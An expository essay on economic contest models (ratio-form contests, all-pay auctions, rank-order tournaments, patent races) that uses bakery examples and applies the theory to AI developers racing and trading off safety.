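# Contest models of research races: relative performance, fixed prizes and cutting corners on safety

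## What a contest is and why losing is costly

In economics, a contest is a game in which rivals make costly or risky choices they cannot take back, and these choices determine each rival's chance of winning a prize. Economists use contest models to study elections, lawsuits, lobbying, wars, sport and the pursuit of patents. More recently, researchers have applied them to research races, in particular to companies racing to build more capable artificial intelligence, to study when a developer gains by giving up safety to get ahead.

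The same structure appears when two bakeries compete to supply a hotel. The hotel invites each to lay out a tasting table and will give one of them a contract worth $10,000. Each bakery pays for its own ingredients, staff hours and trial batches, and the loser gets none of that money back. The contest has n rivals (here two), effort that is gone whether or not it wins, a prize of value V, and a rule that picks the winner. *An Introduction to Contests*, a textbook chapter, describes very different struggles in these terms. In a war the prize is resources and the effort is military spending, while in research the prize may be a patent and the effort is the research budget.

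Contest theorists write the hotel's rule as a *contest success function*, a formula that calculates each rival's probability of winning from the performance of all of them. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012) liken it to a production function, which economists use to calculate how many goods a set of inputs will produce, except that the output is a set of probabilities. Rules differ in *decisiveness*, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Decisiveness is low if the manager chooses a week after the tasting and only half remembers it. If the best table always wins, the contest is an *all-pay auction*, in which the highest effort is certain to win and everyone spends their effort whether or not they win, as in an auction where every bidder pays but only one gets the painting.

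The outcome in all of these depends on *relative performance*, which is how well a rival does compared with the others. A hygiene inspector, by contrast, passes every kitchen that meets the code, so one kitchen's pass doesn't make it harder for another to pass. If both bakeries hire better pastry chefs and their tables improve by the same amount, each would find it easier to meet any fixed standard. But each still has a one-half chance of winning the contract, and both have higher wage bills.

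### Why rivals spend more than they would choose together

Suppose a bakery's chance of winning equals its share of the two bakeries' total spending. The table gives the first bakery's expected profit, which is its chance of winning times $10,000, minus its own spending. The second bakery's expected profits are the same with the roles swapped.

| First bakery spends | Second spends $400 | Second spends $1,600 | Second spends $2,500 |
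|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $4,600 | $1,600 | $979 |
| $1,600 | $6,400 | $3,400 | $2,302 |
| $2,500 | $6,121 | $3,598 | $2,500 |

If both bakeries spend $400, each expects a net gain of $4,600, and together they could hardly do better with the choices in the table. But if the second bakery stays at $400, the first does best by spending $1,600. That is its *best response*, the choice that pays most against a given choice by the rival. The best response to $1,600 is $2,500, and the best response to $2,500 is also $2,500. When both spend $2,500, they are at a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices at which no rival can gain by changing its own choice alone. The equilibrium is the same if the bakeries can spend any amount. Each now expects a net gain of $2,500 instead of $4,600, with the same odds of winning as when both spent $400.

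In the first step of the climb, the first bakery spends $1,200 more, going from $400 to $1,600, and raises its chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, a gain of $3,000. Because the chances must add up to 100 percent, the second bakery's chance falls by 30 points, and it loses $3,000. Together they are $1,200 poorer. Economists call a cost that one party's choice puts on another an externality, and every contest for a single fixed prize has one. Each rival considers the chance of winning it gains but ignores the equal amount it takes from others. Both bakeries would benefit from a promise to stay at $400, but each would have a reason to break it.

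*Rent dissipation* is the share of the prize's value that the rivals together use up in competing for it. The bakeries spend $5,000 on a $10,000 contract, so they dissipate half.

Under other rules, the rivals' total spending can equal the whole prize. In *Search Contests*, Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026) study rivals who pay for one random draw after another, stop when they choose, and win if their accepted draw is the best. Say that a trial recipe costs $100 and the bakery with the best recipe gets the $10,000 contract. If two bakeries compete with no limit on trials, in equilibrium each keeps going until it finds a recipe in the top 2 percent, which takes 50 trials and $5,000 on average. Their expected spending therefore totals $10,000. With four bakeries, each settles for a recipe in the top 4 percent and spends $2,500 on average, so the total is again $10,000. If the number of trials is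 capped, the rivals' expected spending is less than the prize.

These are averages. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* distinguishes between expected spending and actual spending in a particular play when rivals randomize how much they spend. In a particular play, a group can spend more in total than the prize is worth.

### Where the theory came from

The American economist Gordon Tullock came to the subject through a puzzle about monopoly. Mid-twentieth-century economists denounced monopolies, yet they measured only tiny harm from them. Two estimates for the United States put it at 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national product. Tullock (2003) retells his answer in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*. Suppose a firm would earn a monopoly profit of $100 if its competitors disappeared, and can drive them out by spending $99. It will spend the $99 and record a profit of $1,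 so a statistician who looks only at profits will conclude that the monopoly does little harm.

Tullock cared most about money that firms spend to win protection from governments. He added theft as a parallel, since thieves invest in stealing and owners invest in stopping them. Three journals rejected the paper, two because they thought it wrong and one because it thought the ideas already well known. An obscure new journal published it in 1967, to no response that Tullock knew of. Seven years later Anne Krueger, apparently without having seen it, published essentially the same theory in a study of firms competing for import licences, with India and Turkey as her cases. She called the activity *rent-seeking*, and the name stuck. (A rent, loosely, is income above what it takes to keep someone in a line of business.)

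Tullock's contests are close to pure waste, but Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981) showed that a contest need not be. It analyzed what economists now call a *rank-order tournament*, in which prizes are fixed in advance and awarded by rank, and luck also affects measured performance. Two workers each decide how much to invest in skill. Each one's output is skill plus luck, and the worker with the larger output gets the larger prize, whatever the margin. The paper sought to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills do not. The president's salary makes sense as a prize that keeps every vice-president working for it.

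In the equilibrium of this model, each worker invests in skill until the cost of a little more equals the gap between the two prizes multiplied by the chance that the extra skill changes the result. Raising both prizes by the same amount affects who enters the contest but doesn't change effort. Losing is costly to the extent that the loser's position is worse than the winner's, and rivals work harder when that difference is larger.

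Lazear and Rosen also found that, when workers are indifferent to risk, tournaments can produce the efficient amount of effort, as piece rates do. Employers in their model benefit from the output and compete for workers. An employer who sets too wide a gap between the winning and losing prizes induces too much effort and loses workers to one who sets a narrower gap. This result depends on someone setting the prize with the value of the work in mind, and it is hard to see who would do that in a race for market leadership or a scientific first.

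A third line of work, on patent races, developed around the same time. Ozdenoren and Erkurt cite Glenn Loury's 1979 model, an early landmark, for the result that free entry into a research race leads to overinvestment.

### Being first and being best

The hotel could instead have promised the contract to the first bakery whose gluten-free loaf satisfied its chef. In *A comparison of races and tournaments in the field*, Blasco, Boudreau and colleagues call a competition to be first a race and a competition to be best a tournament. A race has a fixed standard and no set date, while a tournament has a fixed date and entrants must beat their best rival. Both reward relative performance, since even in a race a good loaf that arrives second earns nothing. According to the paper's summary of earlier theory, a sponsor who cares more about quality than time should do at least as well with a tournament,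 though a race may reduce the cost of having too many entrants.

Safety testing takes time in a race, and in a tournament it lowers the quality of the product at the time of judging, because the hours and money spent on testing could have gone into improving the product. In both kinds of contest, the *leader* is the rival ahead in performance at a given moment, and a *laggard* is a rival behind.

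Competition in AI fits the fixed-prize model only in part. Ozdenoren and Erkurt give AI laboratories as an example that resembles their model but doesn't match it, because a laboratory's earnings depend on how good its system is and more than one laboratory can profit. A fixed prize V isolates the effect of rivalry, but it leaves out what a laboratory can earn in second place, so it probably overstates how much is at stake in coming first.

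### Safety as something to give up

Models of dangerous research add a second choice, the level of safety, written s. Nearly all of them assume a *safety-performance tradeoff*, meaning that a developer who takes more care performs worse in the race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how language models play an idealized AI race, uses a very simple version from earlier work by Domingos and Han. In every round, a company picks Safe and moves forward 1.0 steps, or picks Unsafe and moves 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, enough for a company that is always unsafe to cover 13.5 steps and one that is always safe to cover 9. At the end, a company that has made unsafe choices risks losing everything it has earned, including the prize.

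The assumed tradeoff between safety and winning does not apply to every precaution. A bakery in a tasting contest will lose if its cream makes the judges sick, so it has good reason to keep the cream cold, and competition if anything strengthens that reason. The tradeoff applies only to precautions that make a disaster less likely without improving the chance of winning. How much of AI safety consists of such precautions is an empirical question, and it cannot be settled with a model that assumes the tradeoff.

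Models also differ in whom a disaster harms. In the game just described, a company's recklessness endangers only its own earnings. Other models have a *common hazard*, a risk of disaster that harms every rival, whoever causes it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), for instance, studies two firms whose advances raise the chance of an event that permanently ends both firms' payoffs. A common hazard adds a second externality to the one in the bakery table, because a firm that speeds up both lowers its rival's chance of winning and exposes that rival to danger.

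Finally, a developer may dislike a particular rival winning, even safely. *Enmity*, written e, is how much worse a rival's safe success is for a developer than its own, on a scale from 0 (no worse) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Enmity widens the gap between winning and losing, the same gap that drives effort in Lazear and Rosen's tournament.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Most of what economists know about such races is theory, which shows what follows from stated assumptions. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms face a common hazard whenever the more advanced firm gets beyond what safety research can handle. They race perpetually when the risk is low, but perpetual racing cannot occur when the risk is high. Counterintuitively, then, a more dangerous technology can be easier to hold back, at least between two firms that understand the danger. Theory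 alone cannot establish whether real developers resemble those firms.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three laboratories racing through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months. Gan took that figure from a published scenario and set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose to race at that speed. The model then implies that a common rule on research would lengthen the period to 69 months. Calibrated models like this one show how large an effect would be if their inputs were right.

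Experiments observe actual choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also reacted to their opponent's last move. Experimenters control the rules, so they can trace behaviour to a player's position in the race, but only under laboratory stakes.

Field studies are closer to ordinary life, but their results can also be ambiguous. *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?* reports that a tournament prize raised work time and effort by over 80 percent compared with no explicit financial incentive. Effort was similar, however, when workers got a piece rate or competed for a smaller prize, so much of the increase may be a response to money rather than rivalry. The study also didn't involve work where hurrying could cause a catastrophe.

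The only direct evidence about AI developers is their own conduct, but it comes from a few companies, and nobody can observe what they would have done without rivals.

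## How the rule for picking the winner sets effort

Each of the two bakeries spent a quarter of the contract's value because the hotel's rule gave it a chance of winning equal to its share of total spending. Under another rule, they would have spent more on the same contract, or nothing. Contest theorists mostly use four rules, which differ in how luck affects the outcome. Luck multiplies effort in the ratio form, adds to effort in the difference form and the rank-order tournament, and is absent from the all-pay auction.

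Take a prize V of 100 and two rivals whose efforts are x and y, and suppose for now that every unit of effort costs 1. One more unit pays for itself if the rise in the chance of winning, multiplied by 100, comes to more than 1. Most of the results below come from working out that rise. (Models with a safety choice need the same quantity, since it measures what a developer gains from slightly better performance.)

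### The ratio form

Under the rule that Tullock proposed in 1980, the first rival's chance of winning is

xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

where the exponent r is the rule's decisiveness. If r is 0, effort makes no difference and the winner is a matter of pure chance. If r is 1, the contest is a raffle in which every unit of effort buys one ticket, which was the bakeries' rule. If r is 2, a rival who spends twice as much as the other is four times as likely to win. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, review a derivation in which each rival's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor. A low r then means a noisy contest, and a high r means one in which effort mostly decides.

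The first rival's expected gain is 100 · xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ) − x. Differentiating the first term gives the value of one more unit of effort:

100 · r · xʳ⁻¹ · yʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)²

Two equal rivals choose the same effort. When y equals x, the expression simplifies to 25r / x, which equals the unit's cost of 1 when x is 25r. Each rival therefore spends 25 when r is 1 and 50 when r is 2. For n equal rivals, Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives the effort of each as r(n − 1)V / n².

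| Decisiveness r | Rivals n | Each spends | Total spent | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 1 | 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

Because the prize is 100, total spending is also the percentage of the rent that is dissipated. As more rivals enter, each spends less because its chance of winning is smaller, but together they spend more. Each rival's expected gain also falls quickly. When r is 1, each of n rivals expects to gain 100 / n², so entry stops at five rivals if they could earn 4 doing something else, and at ten if they could earn only 1.

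Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived the formula from a few conditions. Any effort must give some chance of winning. More effort must raise a rival's own chance and lower everyone else's. If two rivals swap efforts, their chances must swap too. If a rival leaves, its effort must stop mattering, and the chances of those who remain must grow in proportion, so that one who was twice as likely to win as another stays twice as likely. Any rule that meets these conditions converts each rival's effort into a score and makes its chance equal to its share of the total score. If the chances also stay the same whether effort is measured in dollars or cents, the score must be xʳ.

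Corchón considers it debatable that the remaining contestants' chances grow in proportion when one drops out, and shows how this can fail in a league of three teams. Team A takes four points from its matches against B, which takes one. B beats C twice, for six points. Either A or C wins both of their matches against each other, with equal probability. If A wins them, it wins the league with ten points, and if C wins them, B wins the league with seven. C never comes first, but its presence reduces A's chance of winning the league from certainty to one half. A third company in a research race could have a similar effect by drawing customers or staff away from only one of the leaders.

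### The all-pay auction

As r grows, even a small lead in effort comes close to guaranteeing the prize. In the limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, where the higher effort always wins.

The all-pay auction has no equilibrium in *pure strategies*, in which each rival chooses a definite effort. If both rivals spend 60, either would do better with 61. If one spends 61 and the other 60, the lower spender is sure to lose and would do better with nothing. The higher spender could then win with 1, but the other would then do better with 2. The equilibrium is in *mixed strategies*, meaning that each rival picks its effort at random with set probabilities, so that the other cannot predict it and narrowly outspend it.

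A rival randomizes only among efforts that give it the same expected gain, since otherwise it would choose the best of them. If F(x) is the chance that the other rival spends less than x, spending x brings an expected gain of 100 · F(x) − x. In equilibrium, an effort close to zero almost never wins and costs almost nothing, so the expected gain shared by all efforts in use must be zero. That gives F(x) = x / 100, which makes every amount between 0 and 100 equally likely.

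Each rival spends 50 on average and expects to gain nothing. Expected rent dissipation is complete, meaning that their combined spending equals the prize of 100 on average. In half of all plays, they spend more than 100 between them. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* describes how this can happen in single plays.

With five equal rivals, the chance that all four others spend less than x has to be x / 100, so F(x) is the fourth root of x / 100. Each rival spends 20 on average, but half the time it spends less than 6.25, and about one time in six it spends more than 50. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, found that with three or more equal rivals this is one of infinitely many equilibria. In others, some rivals often or always stay out while at least two compete over the whole range. In all of them, each rival's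 expected gain is zero and expected total spending is 100.

### The difference form

*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) criticizes the ratio form for ruling out peace and one-sided surrender as equilibria, since both happen in real conflicts. Under the ratio form, a rival who makes no effort has no chance against one who makes even a tiny effort. If two rivals were at peace, either could therefore raise its chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent with a tiny effort. If one surrendered, the other would cut its own effort to almost nothing, and the first would then return.

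Hirshleifer's alternative makes the first rival's chance depend on the difference between the efforts:

1 / (1 + exp(k(y − x)))

Here k measures decisiveness. Economists also call this rule the logit form. When k is 0.04, a rival who spends nothing still has a 12 percent chance of winning against an opponent who spends 50.

When two rivals exert equal effort, whatever its level, one more unit raises a rival's chance of winning by k / 4, which is worth 25k if the prize is 100. If k is 0.04, the first unit is worth exactly its cost of 1, and later units are worth less because the rival adding them is already ahead. At this k or any smaller one, neither rival spends anything, so each expects 50 and rent dissipation is zero.

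When k is 0.1, one more unit of effort is worth 2.5 at every tie, so no tie can last. As the rivals raise their effort, the expected gain shrinks until one of them does better by dropping to zero. The other can then cut back, which brings the first one in again. Equal rivals must therefore randomise, as in the all-pay auction. Ewerhart and Sun report in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that, with n rivals, at most one is active when luck plays a large or moderate part, and some randomise when it plays a small one.

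Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited clashes on open ground with full information, and the difference form suited conflicts with places to hide, poor information and winners who tire. Corchón objects that under the difference form, the odds depend on the units used to measure spending. A modeller can fix that by rescaling k, but real growth in spending also changes the odds. If two companies with budgets of 10 and 20 both grow a hundredfold, their odds stay the same under the ratio form, but under the difference form with the same k, a modest advantage becomes near-certain victory. That is hard to believe of an industry whose budgets grow fast, unless k falls as budgets grow.

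### The rank-order tournament

Lazear and Rosen's tournament also adds luck to effort, but it has two features that Hirshleifer's version of the difference form lacks. The loser gets a prize too, and each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. The rising cost lets the rivals settle on a level of effort, because without it they would keep raising their effort from every tie.

Call the winner's prize W₁, the loser's prize W₂ and the cost of effort C(x). The first rival wins if its lead in effort, x − y, is larger than the other's lead in luck. One more unit of effort changes the result only if the difference in luck happens to fall in the narrow band where that unit matters. The probability of this, per unit of effort, is the density of the difference in luck at that point, which Lazear and Rosen write as g. Two equal rivals are tied in effort, so the relevant point is zero, and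 in equilibrium

marginal cost of effort = (W₁ − W₂) · g(0)

Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, and effort x costs x² / 40, so the next unit costs x / 20. Suppose also that the difference in luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. Its density at zero is about 0.02, so one more unit of effort changes the winner in about two of every hundred contests. That unit is worth 100 × 0.02, or 2, so each rival stops when x / 20 equals 2, at an effort of 40. This effort costs 40 and leaves each rival an expected gain of 10. If the organiser raises both prizes by 10, effort stays at 40 because the gap between them is still 100.

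Doubling the spread of luck halves the density to 0.01. Each rival now stops at an effort of 20, which costs 10. More luck lowers effort because a slightly better performance is less likely to decide the result. A low r or k lowers effort for the same reason.

### What the loser receives

The loser's prize affects effort under all four rules. If the winner receives V and a loser receives L, a rival's expected gain is L + p(V − L) − cost, where p is its chance of winning. Every rival gets at least L, so they compete only for V − L. Raising the loser's prize by a dollar therefore reduces effort as much as cutting the winner's prize by a dollar.

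A loser's prize of 40 cuts each rival's spending from 25 to 15 in the ratio form with r equal to 1. In the all-pay auction, it leads the rivals to randomise between 0 and 60, and each expects 40 instead of nothing. In the difference form, it can end the competition. When k is 0.06 and the loser gets nothing, one more unit of spending at a tie is worth 1.5, and the rivals compete. With 40 for the loser, that unit is worth 0.9, less than it costs, so neither rival spends anything.

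An organiser can also reduce effort without increasing the total prize. In the tournament with less luck, splitting the 100 into 75 for the winner and 25 for the loser halves the gap between the prizes. Effort falls from 40 to 20 and its cost from 40 to 10, so each rival's expected gain rises from 10 to 40.

Rivals spend more when losing leaves them worse off than before. Suppose the loser in the two-rival raffle forfeits 40, and that a rival who refuses to compete forfeits it too. The gap between winning and losing is now 140, so each spends 35 and expects a net loss of 5. Both would be better off if the contest had never begun, but neither would gain by dropping out.

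### Why a weak rival gives up and a strong one relaxes

So far the rivals have been equal. In the raffle, a rival who values the prize at 100 does best by spending √(100y) − y when the other spends y.

| The other rival spends | Best response |
|---|---|
| 4 | 16 |
| 25 | 25 |
| 49 | 21 |
| 81 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

A contestant's best level of effort first rises and then falls as the rival's effort increases. A small effort already wins most of the time against a rival who barely tries, so more would be wasted. When the rival tries very hard, extra effort raises the chance of winning too little to be worthwhile. Competition is most intense when rivals are closely matched.

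A rival can be weak because they value the prize less or find effort more burdensome. A rival who finds each unit of effort twice as burdensome chooses the same effort as one who values the prize at half as much. The table below keeps the strong rival's value at 100 and lowers the weak one's. The figures for the ratio form use Corchón's formulas. Those for the all-pay auction use the equilibrium that Hillman and Riley (1989) present in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* and Baye and colleagues restate. The all-pay figures are averages, since both rivals randomise their effort.

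| Weak rival's value | Raffle (r = 1): strong, weak | All-pay auction: strong, weak | Weak rival spends nothing in the auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25, 25 | 50, 50 | never |
| 50 | 22.2, 11.1 | 25, 12.5 | half the time |
| 20 | 13.9, 2.8 | 10, 2 | four times in five |

In the auction, the weak rival will never spend more than the prize is worth to it, so the strong one never needs to spend more than that. When the weak rival's value is 50, the strong one randomises its effort between 0 and 50, and its average effort is half what it would be against an equal. Its expected gain is 50, the difference between its own value of 100 and the weak rival's 50. The weak rival's expected gain is zero, so it loses nothing by staying out, which it does half the time.

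A more decisive rule draws more effort from equal rivals but can draw less when one is much weaker. Between equals, the auction draws spending of 100 and the raffle 50. When the weak rival values the prize at 20, the auction draws 12 and the raffle 16.7, because a few raffle tickets give even a weak rival a fair chance. The raffle draws more once the weak rival's value falls below about 41 percent of the strong one's. Jia and colleagues cite earlier work by Fang on how unequal values can make the raffle draw more effort. A modeller who assumes equal rivals will therefore overstate how much effort a winner-take-all market produces in a race with a clear favourite.

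Corchón's formulas imply that the strong rival in a raffle does better by competing than by letting a coin toss decide the winner if the weak rival values the prize at less than 41 percent of what the strong one does. When the prize is worth 100 to the strong rival and 20 to the weak one, the strong rival expects 69 from the contest and 50 from the coin toss. It may therefore have no interest in a truce that settles the prize by coin toss. Equal rivals always prefer the coin toss.

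In the difference form, a weak rival can give up entirely. In Hirshleifer's example, k is 0.04 and the rivals value the prize at 400 and 100. The strong rival spends 65.8 and wins 93 percent of the time, while the weak one spends nothing and still has an expected payoff of 6.7. In the raffle, two rivals always both spend something, but a third may stay out. Two rivals who each value the prize at 100 spend 50 between them, so a newcomer's first unit of effort gives a chance of roughly 1 in 50, and anyone who values the prize at 50 or less stays out. If five such rivals are already competing, that threshold rises to 80. Hillman and Riley used this kind of discouragement to explain why few groups lobby for a given political favour and why they spend little compared with what it is worth.

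Some disadvantages come from the rule itself. Suppose two raffle players each value the prize at 100, but the organiser counts each of the first player's tickets four times. By Corchón's formula, each player spends 16 instead of 25, and the first player wins 80 percent of the time. Both spend less because either player's extra ticket is now less likely to change the result.

A head start in a tournament works the same way. In the version with more luck, where equal rivals each choose an effort of 20, a head start of 40 units reduces both efforts to about 12, because the luck needed to overturn such a lead is rarer. In Lazear and Rosen's model, an employer who wants hard work from workers of unequal skill must either widen the gap between the prizes or give the weaker worker a head start that offsets the full difference in skill. These results apply to contests in which everyone chooses once.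 When leads build up over time, other considerations arise because a laggard can watch the leader and react.

### When no definite effort is an equilibrium

For two rivals in the ratio form, the formula x = 25r no longer gives an equilibrium once r passes 2. When r is 3, for example, it gives 75 each. The rivals would spend 150 in total on a prize of 100 and each expect to lose 25, so either would do better to quit and lose nothing. The formula fails here because the calculus used to derive it considers only slightly higher or lower effort, and quitting is a large change.

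The error had a long life. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, trace it through years of writing on rent-seeking, including an experiment by Millner and Pratt. With an $8 prize and r equal to 3, Millner and Pratt took the theory to predict that each player would spend $6, which is 150 percent of the prize between two players. Their participants spent $3.34 on average, or 84 percent between them. The data seemed to refute the theory, but the prediction was wrong. (Real people do often overspend, as other laboratory experiments have found.)

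Baye and colleagues also proved that two rivals' total expected spending cannot exceed the prize in any equilibrium, for any value of r. Each rival can guarantee a gain of at least zero by spending nothing, so neither has a negative expected gain in equilibrium. The sum of their expected gains, which equals the prize minus their total expected spending, therefore cannot be negative.

When r is above 2, the rivals randomise how much they spend. In a small case that Baye and colleagues solve, the prize is 3, r is 3, and the rivals can spend only whole units. Each spends nothing with probability 1/7, one unit with probability 3/7 and two units with probability 3/7. Together they spend 86 percent of the prize on average. If they can spend any amount, the figure rises to 100 percent. Between equal rivals, then, raising r increases expected dissipation until r reaches 2, when the whole prize is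 dissipated, and raising r further does not increase it.

The limit on r falls as the number of rivals grows. Under Corchón's formula, n equal rivals have a negative expected gain once r exceeds n / (n − 1), which is 1.25 for five rivals. With an exponent of 1.5 and a prize of 100, two rivals spend 75 in total, but for five the formula gives 120, which is more than the prize.

The formula fails when there is too little luck. Halving the spread of luck in the earlier example raises the density at a tie to 0.04, and the formula then gives an effort of 80, which would cost each rival 160 for a prize of 100. Lazear and Rosen acknowledge in a footnote that a pure-strategy equilibrium requires enough luck, and from then on they assume that such an equilibrium exists.

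A reader can catch most of these mistakes by comparing a rival's expected gain at the effort a model reports with the gain from making no effort. If quitting gives the larger gain, the reported effort is not an equilibrium. When losers receive nothing and quitting has no penalty, a total effort above the value of the prize is an even quicker sign of error. Readers also have reason to doubt any paper that keeps using the same smooth formula for effort as it makes a contest steadily more decisive, or that gives a single figure for effort in an all-pay auction between equals. Theory predicts a spread of efforts in such an auction, so one cautious or reckless rival is weak evidence about whether the model is right.

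## When a research race is a contest

In *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, Baye and Hoppe (2003) showed that several innovation tournaments and patent races are strategically equivalent to a rent-seeking contest. Two games are *strategically equivalent* if the players face the same choices and every combination of choices brings them the same payoffs, even if the games describe different situations. They then have the same equilibria, so economists can apply a result about lobbying to research, or the reverse. The ratio form can therefore describe some research races, even though no judge counts how much each laboratory has spent. The equivalence holds only under certain conditions, which the simplest cases illustrate.

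### The best idea wins

Suppose each bakery decides in advance how many trial recipes to make, and the best recipe wins the contract. The first bakery makes 30 and the second makes 10. If every recipe's quality is an independent random draw from the same distribution, each of the 40 is equally likely to be the best, so the first bakery's chance of winning is 30/40, or 75 percent. In general, a rival who makes zᵢ of the Z draws wins with probability zᵢ / Z. This holds whether most recipes are about equally good or a few are far better than the rest.

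The research tournament in Fullerton and McAfee (1999), *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, works this way. Their proof uses calculus, which also covers fractional amounts of research. Let F(x) be the chance that one draw is worse than x, and f(x) its density. All the other rivals' draws are worse than x with probability F(x) raised to the power Z − zᵢ, and the density of rival i's own best draw is zᵢ · F(x)^(zᵢ − 1) · f(x). Multiplying the two, integrating over x and substituting u for F(x) gives

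∫₀¹ zᵢ · u^(Z − 1) du = zᵢ / Z

If every recipe costs $100, a bakery's share of the recipes equals its share of the spending. This is the bakeries' original contest, in which each spends $2,500 on 25 recipes in equilibrium. If research has diminishing returns, so that spending x buys only √x draws, the contest takes the ratio form with a decisiveness of one half, because decisiveness in a race for ideas measures how well money turns into ideas.

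The proof assumes that draws are independent. If a bakery's 30 recipes are all variations on one cake, it has fewer than 30 real chances and wins less than 75 percent of the time. The proof also assumes that the bakeries commit to a number of recipes. When they could stop after any recipe, as in the model of Ozdenoren and Erkurt, each spent $5,000 instead. A bakery that stops with a recipe that only just meets the equilibrium standard is sure to lose, because its rival holds out for something better, so stopping there is worth nothing. Since the bakery is indifferent at that point between stopping and trying again, trying again is also worth nothing, and competition uses up the whole prize. Real laboratories can usually carry on after a disappointing result, so the simple share formula may understate their spending.

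### The first discovery wins

In the patent race of Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm invests once, at the start, and its investment determines its success rate h. In any short interval of length dt, the firm makes the discovery with probability h · dt. Past failures don't change this probability. The first firm to succeed gets V and the others get nothing. Here r is the rate at which firms discount the future, not the decisiveness exponent.

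Let H be the sum of all the firms' success rates. The chance that nobody has succeeded by time t is e^(−Ht), and a prize won at time t is worth V · e^(−rt) today. Adding up firm i's chances of winning at every possible time gives its expected discounted prize:

∫₀^∞ V · hᵢ · e^(−(H + r)t) dt = V · hᵢ / (H + r)

The right-hand side equals V · (hᵢ / H) · (H / (H + r)). The first fraction is the firm's chance of being first, and the second is the average share of the prize's value that remains after the wait. If r is zero, the second fraction is 1 and the race is a contest for a fixed prize, with success rates in place of raffle tickets. If r is above zero, a firm that speeds up also brings the prize forward, which makes it worth more. The table shows what happens when one of two equal firms doubles its success rate, for a prize of 100 and before the cost of the extra research.

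| Discount rate | Each firm's initial success rate per year | First firm gains | Rival loses | Gain to both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0 |
| 5 percent | 0.5 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 percent | 0.05 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

In the middle row, the firms start out expecting a discovery in one year, and about nine tenths of the first firm's gain comes out of its rival's pocket. In the last row they expect to wait ten years, and only half does. A race toward something that everyone believes is close is therefore nearly a pure contest. (The discount rate covers only the firms' own impatience. Patients waiting for a drug have a separate interest in speed.)

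Loury found that firms invest more than would be best for them jointly, because each ignores the loss it causes its rivals. Adding firms makes each one invest less, but the discovery still comes sooner. Too many firms enter the race. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper with the same title, made one change to the model by having each firm pay x per year until the race ends, plus a fixed cost K. A firm's expected payoff is then (V · hᵢ − x) / (H + r) − K, and an extra rival makes each firm spend more.

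The results reverse because the firm compares different things in each model. In Loury's model, it considers how likely an extra dollar is to change the winner, which becomes less likely as the number of rivals grows. In Lee and Wilde's, it compares winning now with staying in the race, and staying is worth little when there are many rivals. Whether more competitors will speed up each developer therefore depends partly on whether its costs are paid once, like the cost of a building, or continue during the race, like salaries. Reinganum pointed out that both models are also limited because each firm picks a single level of investment and cannot adjust it as the race unfolds.

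### Why sponsors keep the field small

Sponsors organise some research contests. According to *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor 1995), a sponsor may be unable to write an ordinary research contract because it cannot observe how hard researchers work and a court cannot verify what they found. The sponsor can still promise a fixed prize for the best result.

Because entry has a cost, a sponsor can spend less by limiting the number of entrants. Suppose the hotel wants 100 trial recipes at $100 each, and every bakery that enters also spends $300 on preparation. With two bakeries, a prize of $20,000 gets 50 recipes from each. Each bakery expects $10,000 in prize money and spends $5,300, so it would pay up to $4,700 for a place. If the hotel charges that much, its net cost is $10,600. With five bakeries, a prize of $12,500 gets the same 100 recipes, but each bakery would pay only $200 for a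 place, and the hotel's net cost is $11,500. In both cases the hotel's net cost covers the recipes and the preparation, so extra bakeries only add preparation costs. A single bakery would have no rival and so would make no recipes, which means two is the cheapest number of entrants. Fullerton and McAfee prove that two is also cheapest when firms' research costs differ, provided that the ratio of the highest entrant's cost to the average does not fall as more firms enter.

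Choosing the two contestants is harder. Fullerton and McAfee found that, for some distributions of costs, a standard auction for places does not select the lowest-cost researchers. A sponsor also has to watch for head starts, which can discourage research. Suppose everyone knows that one bakery already has a recipe better than 99 percent of what a new trial would produce. A $100 trial then has less than a 1 percent chance of winning the $10,000 contract, so nobody does any research.

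Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, also favour two contestants. Within a large class of contests, a buyer who cannot charge for entry does best by inviting two suppliers to innovate and then bid the prize they want for the result. If one supplier is more efficient, the buyer should handicap it.

Taylor gave another reason to restrict entry, which is that each researcher works less as more contestants enter. Ozdenoren and Erkurt found an error in Taylor's derivation. When rivals can make only a limited number of attempts, an extra contestant can lead the others to hold out for a better result. For example, bakeries might be allowed to make at most two recipes each, at $500 a recipe, and keep the better one. By Ozdenoren and Erkurt's formulas, each of two bakeries stops after the first recipe only if it is in the top 24 percent. With three bakeries, each stops only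 if it is in the top 19 percent. At $2,500 a recipe, a third bakery has the effect Taylor described, and the threshold drops from the top 60 percent to the top 70 percent.

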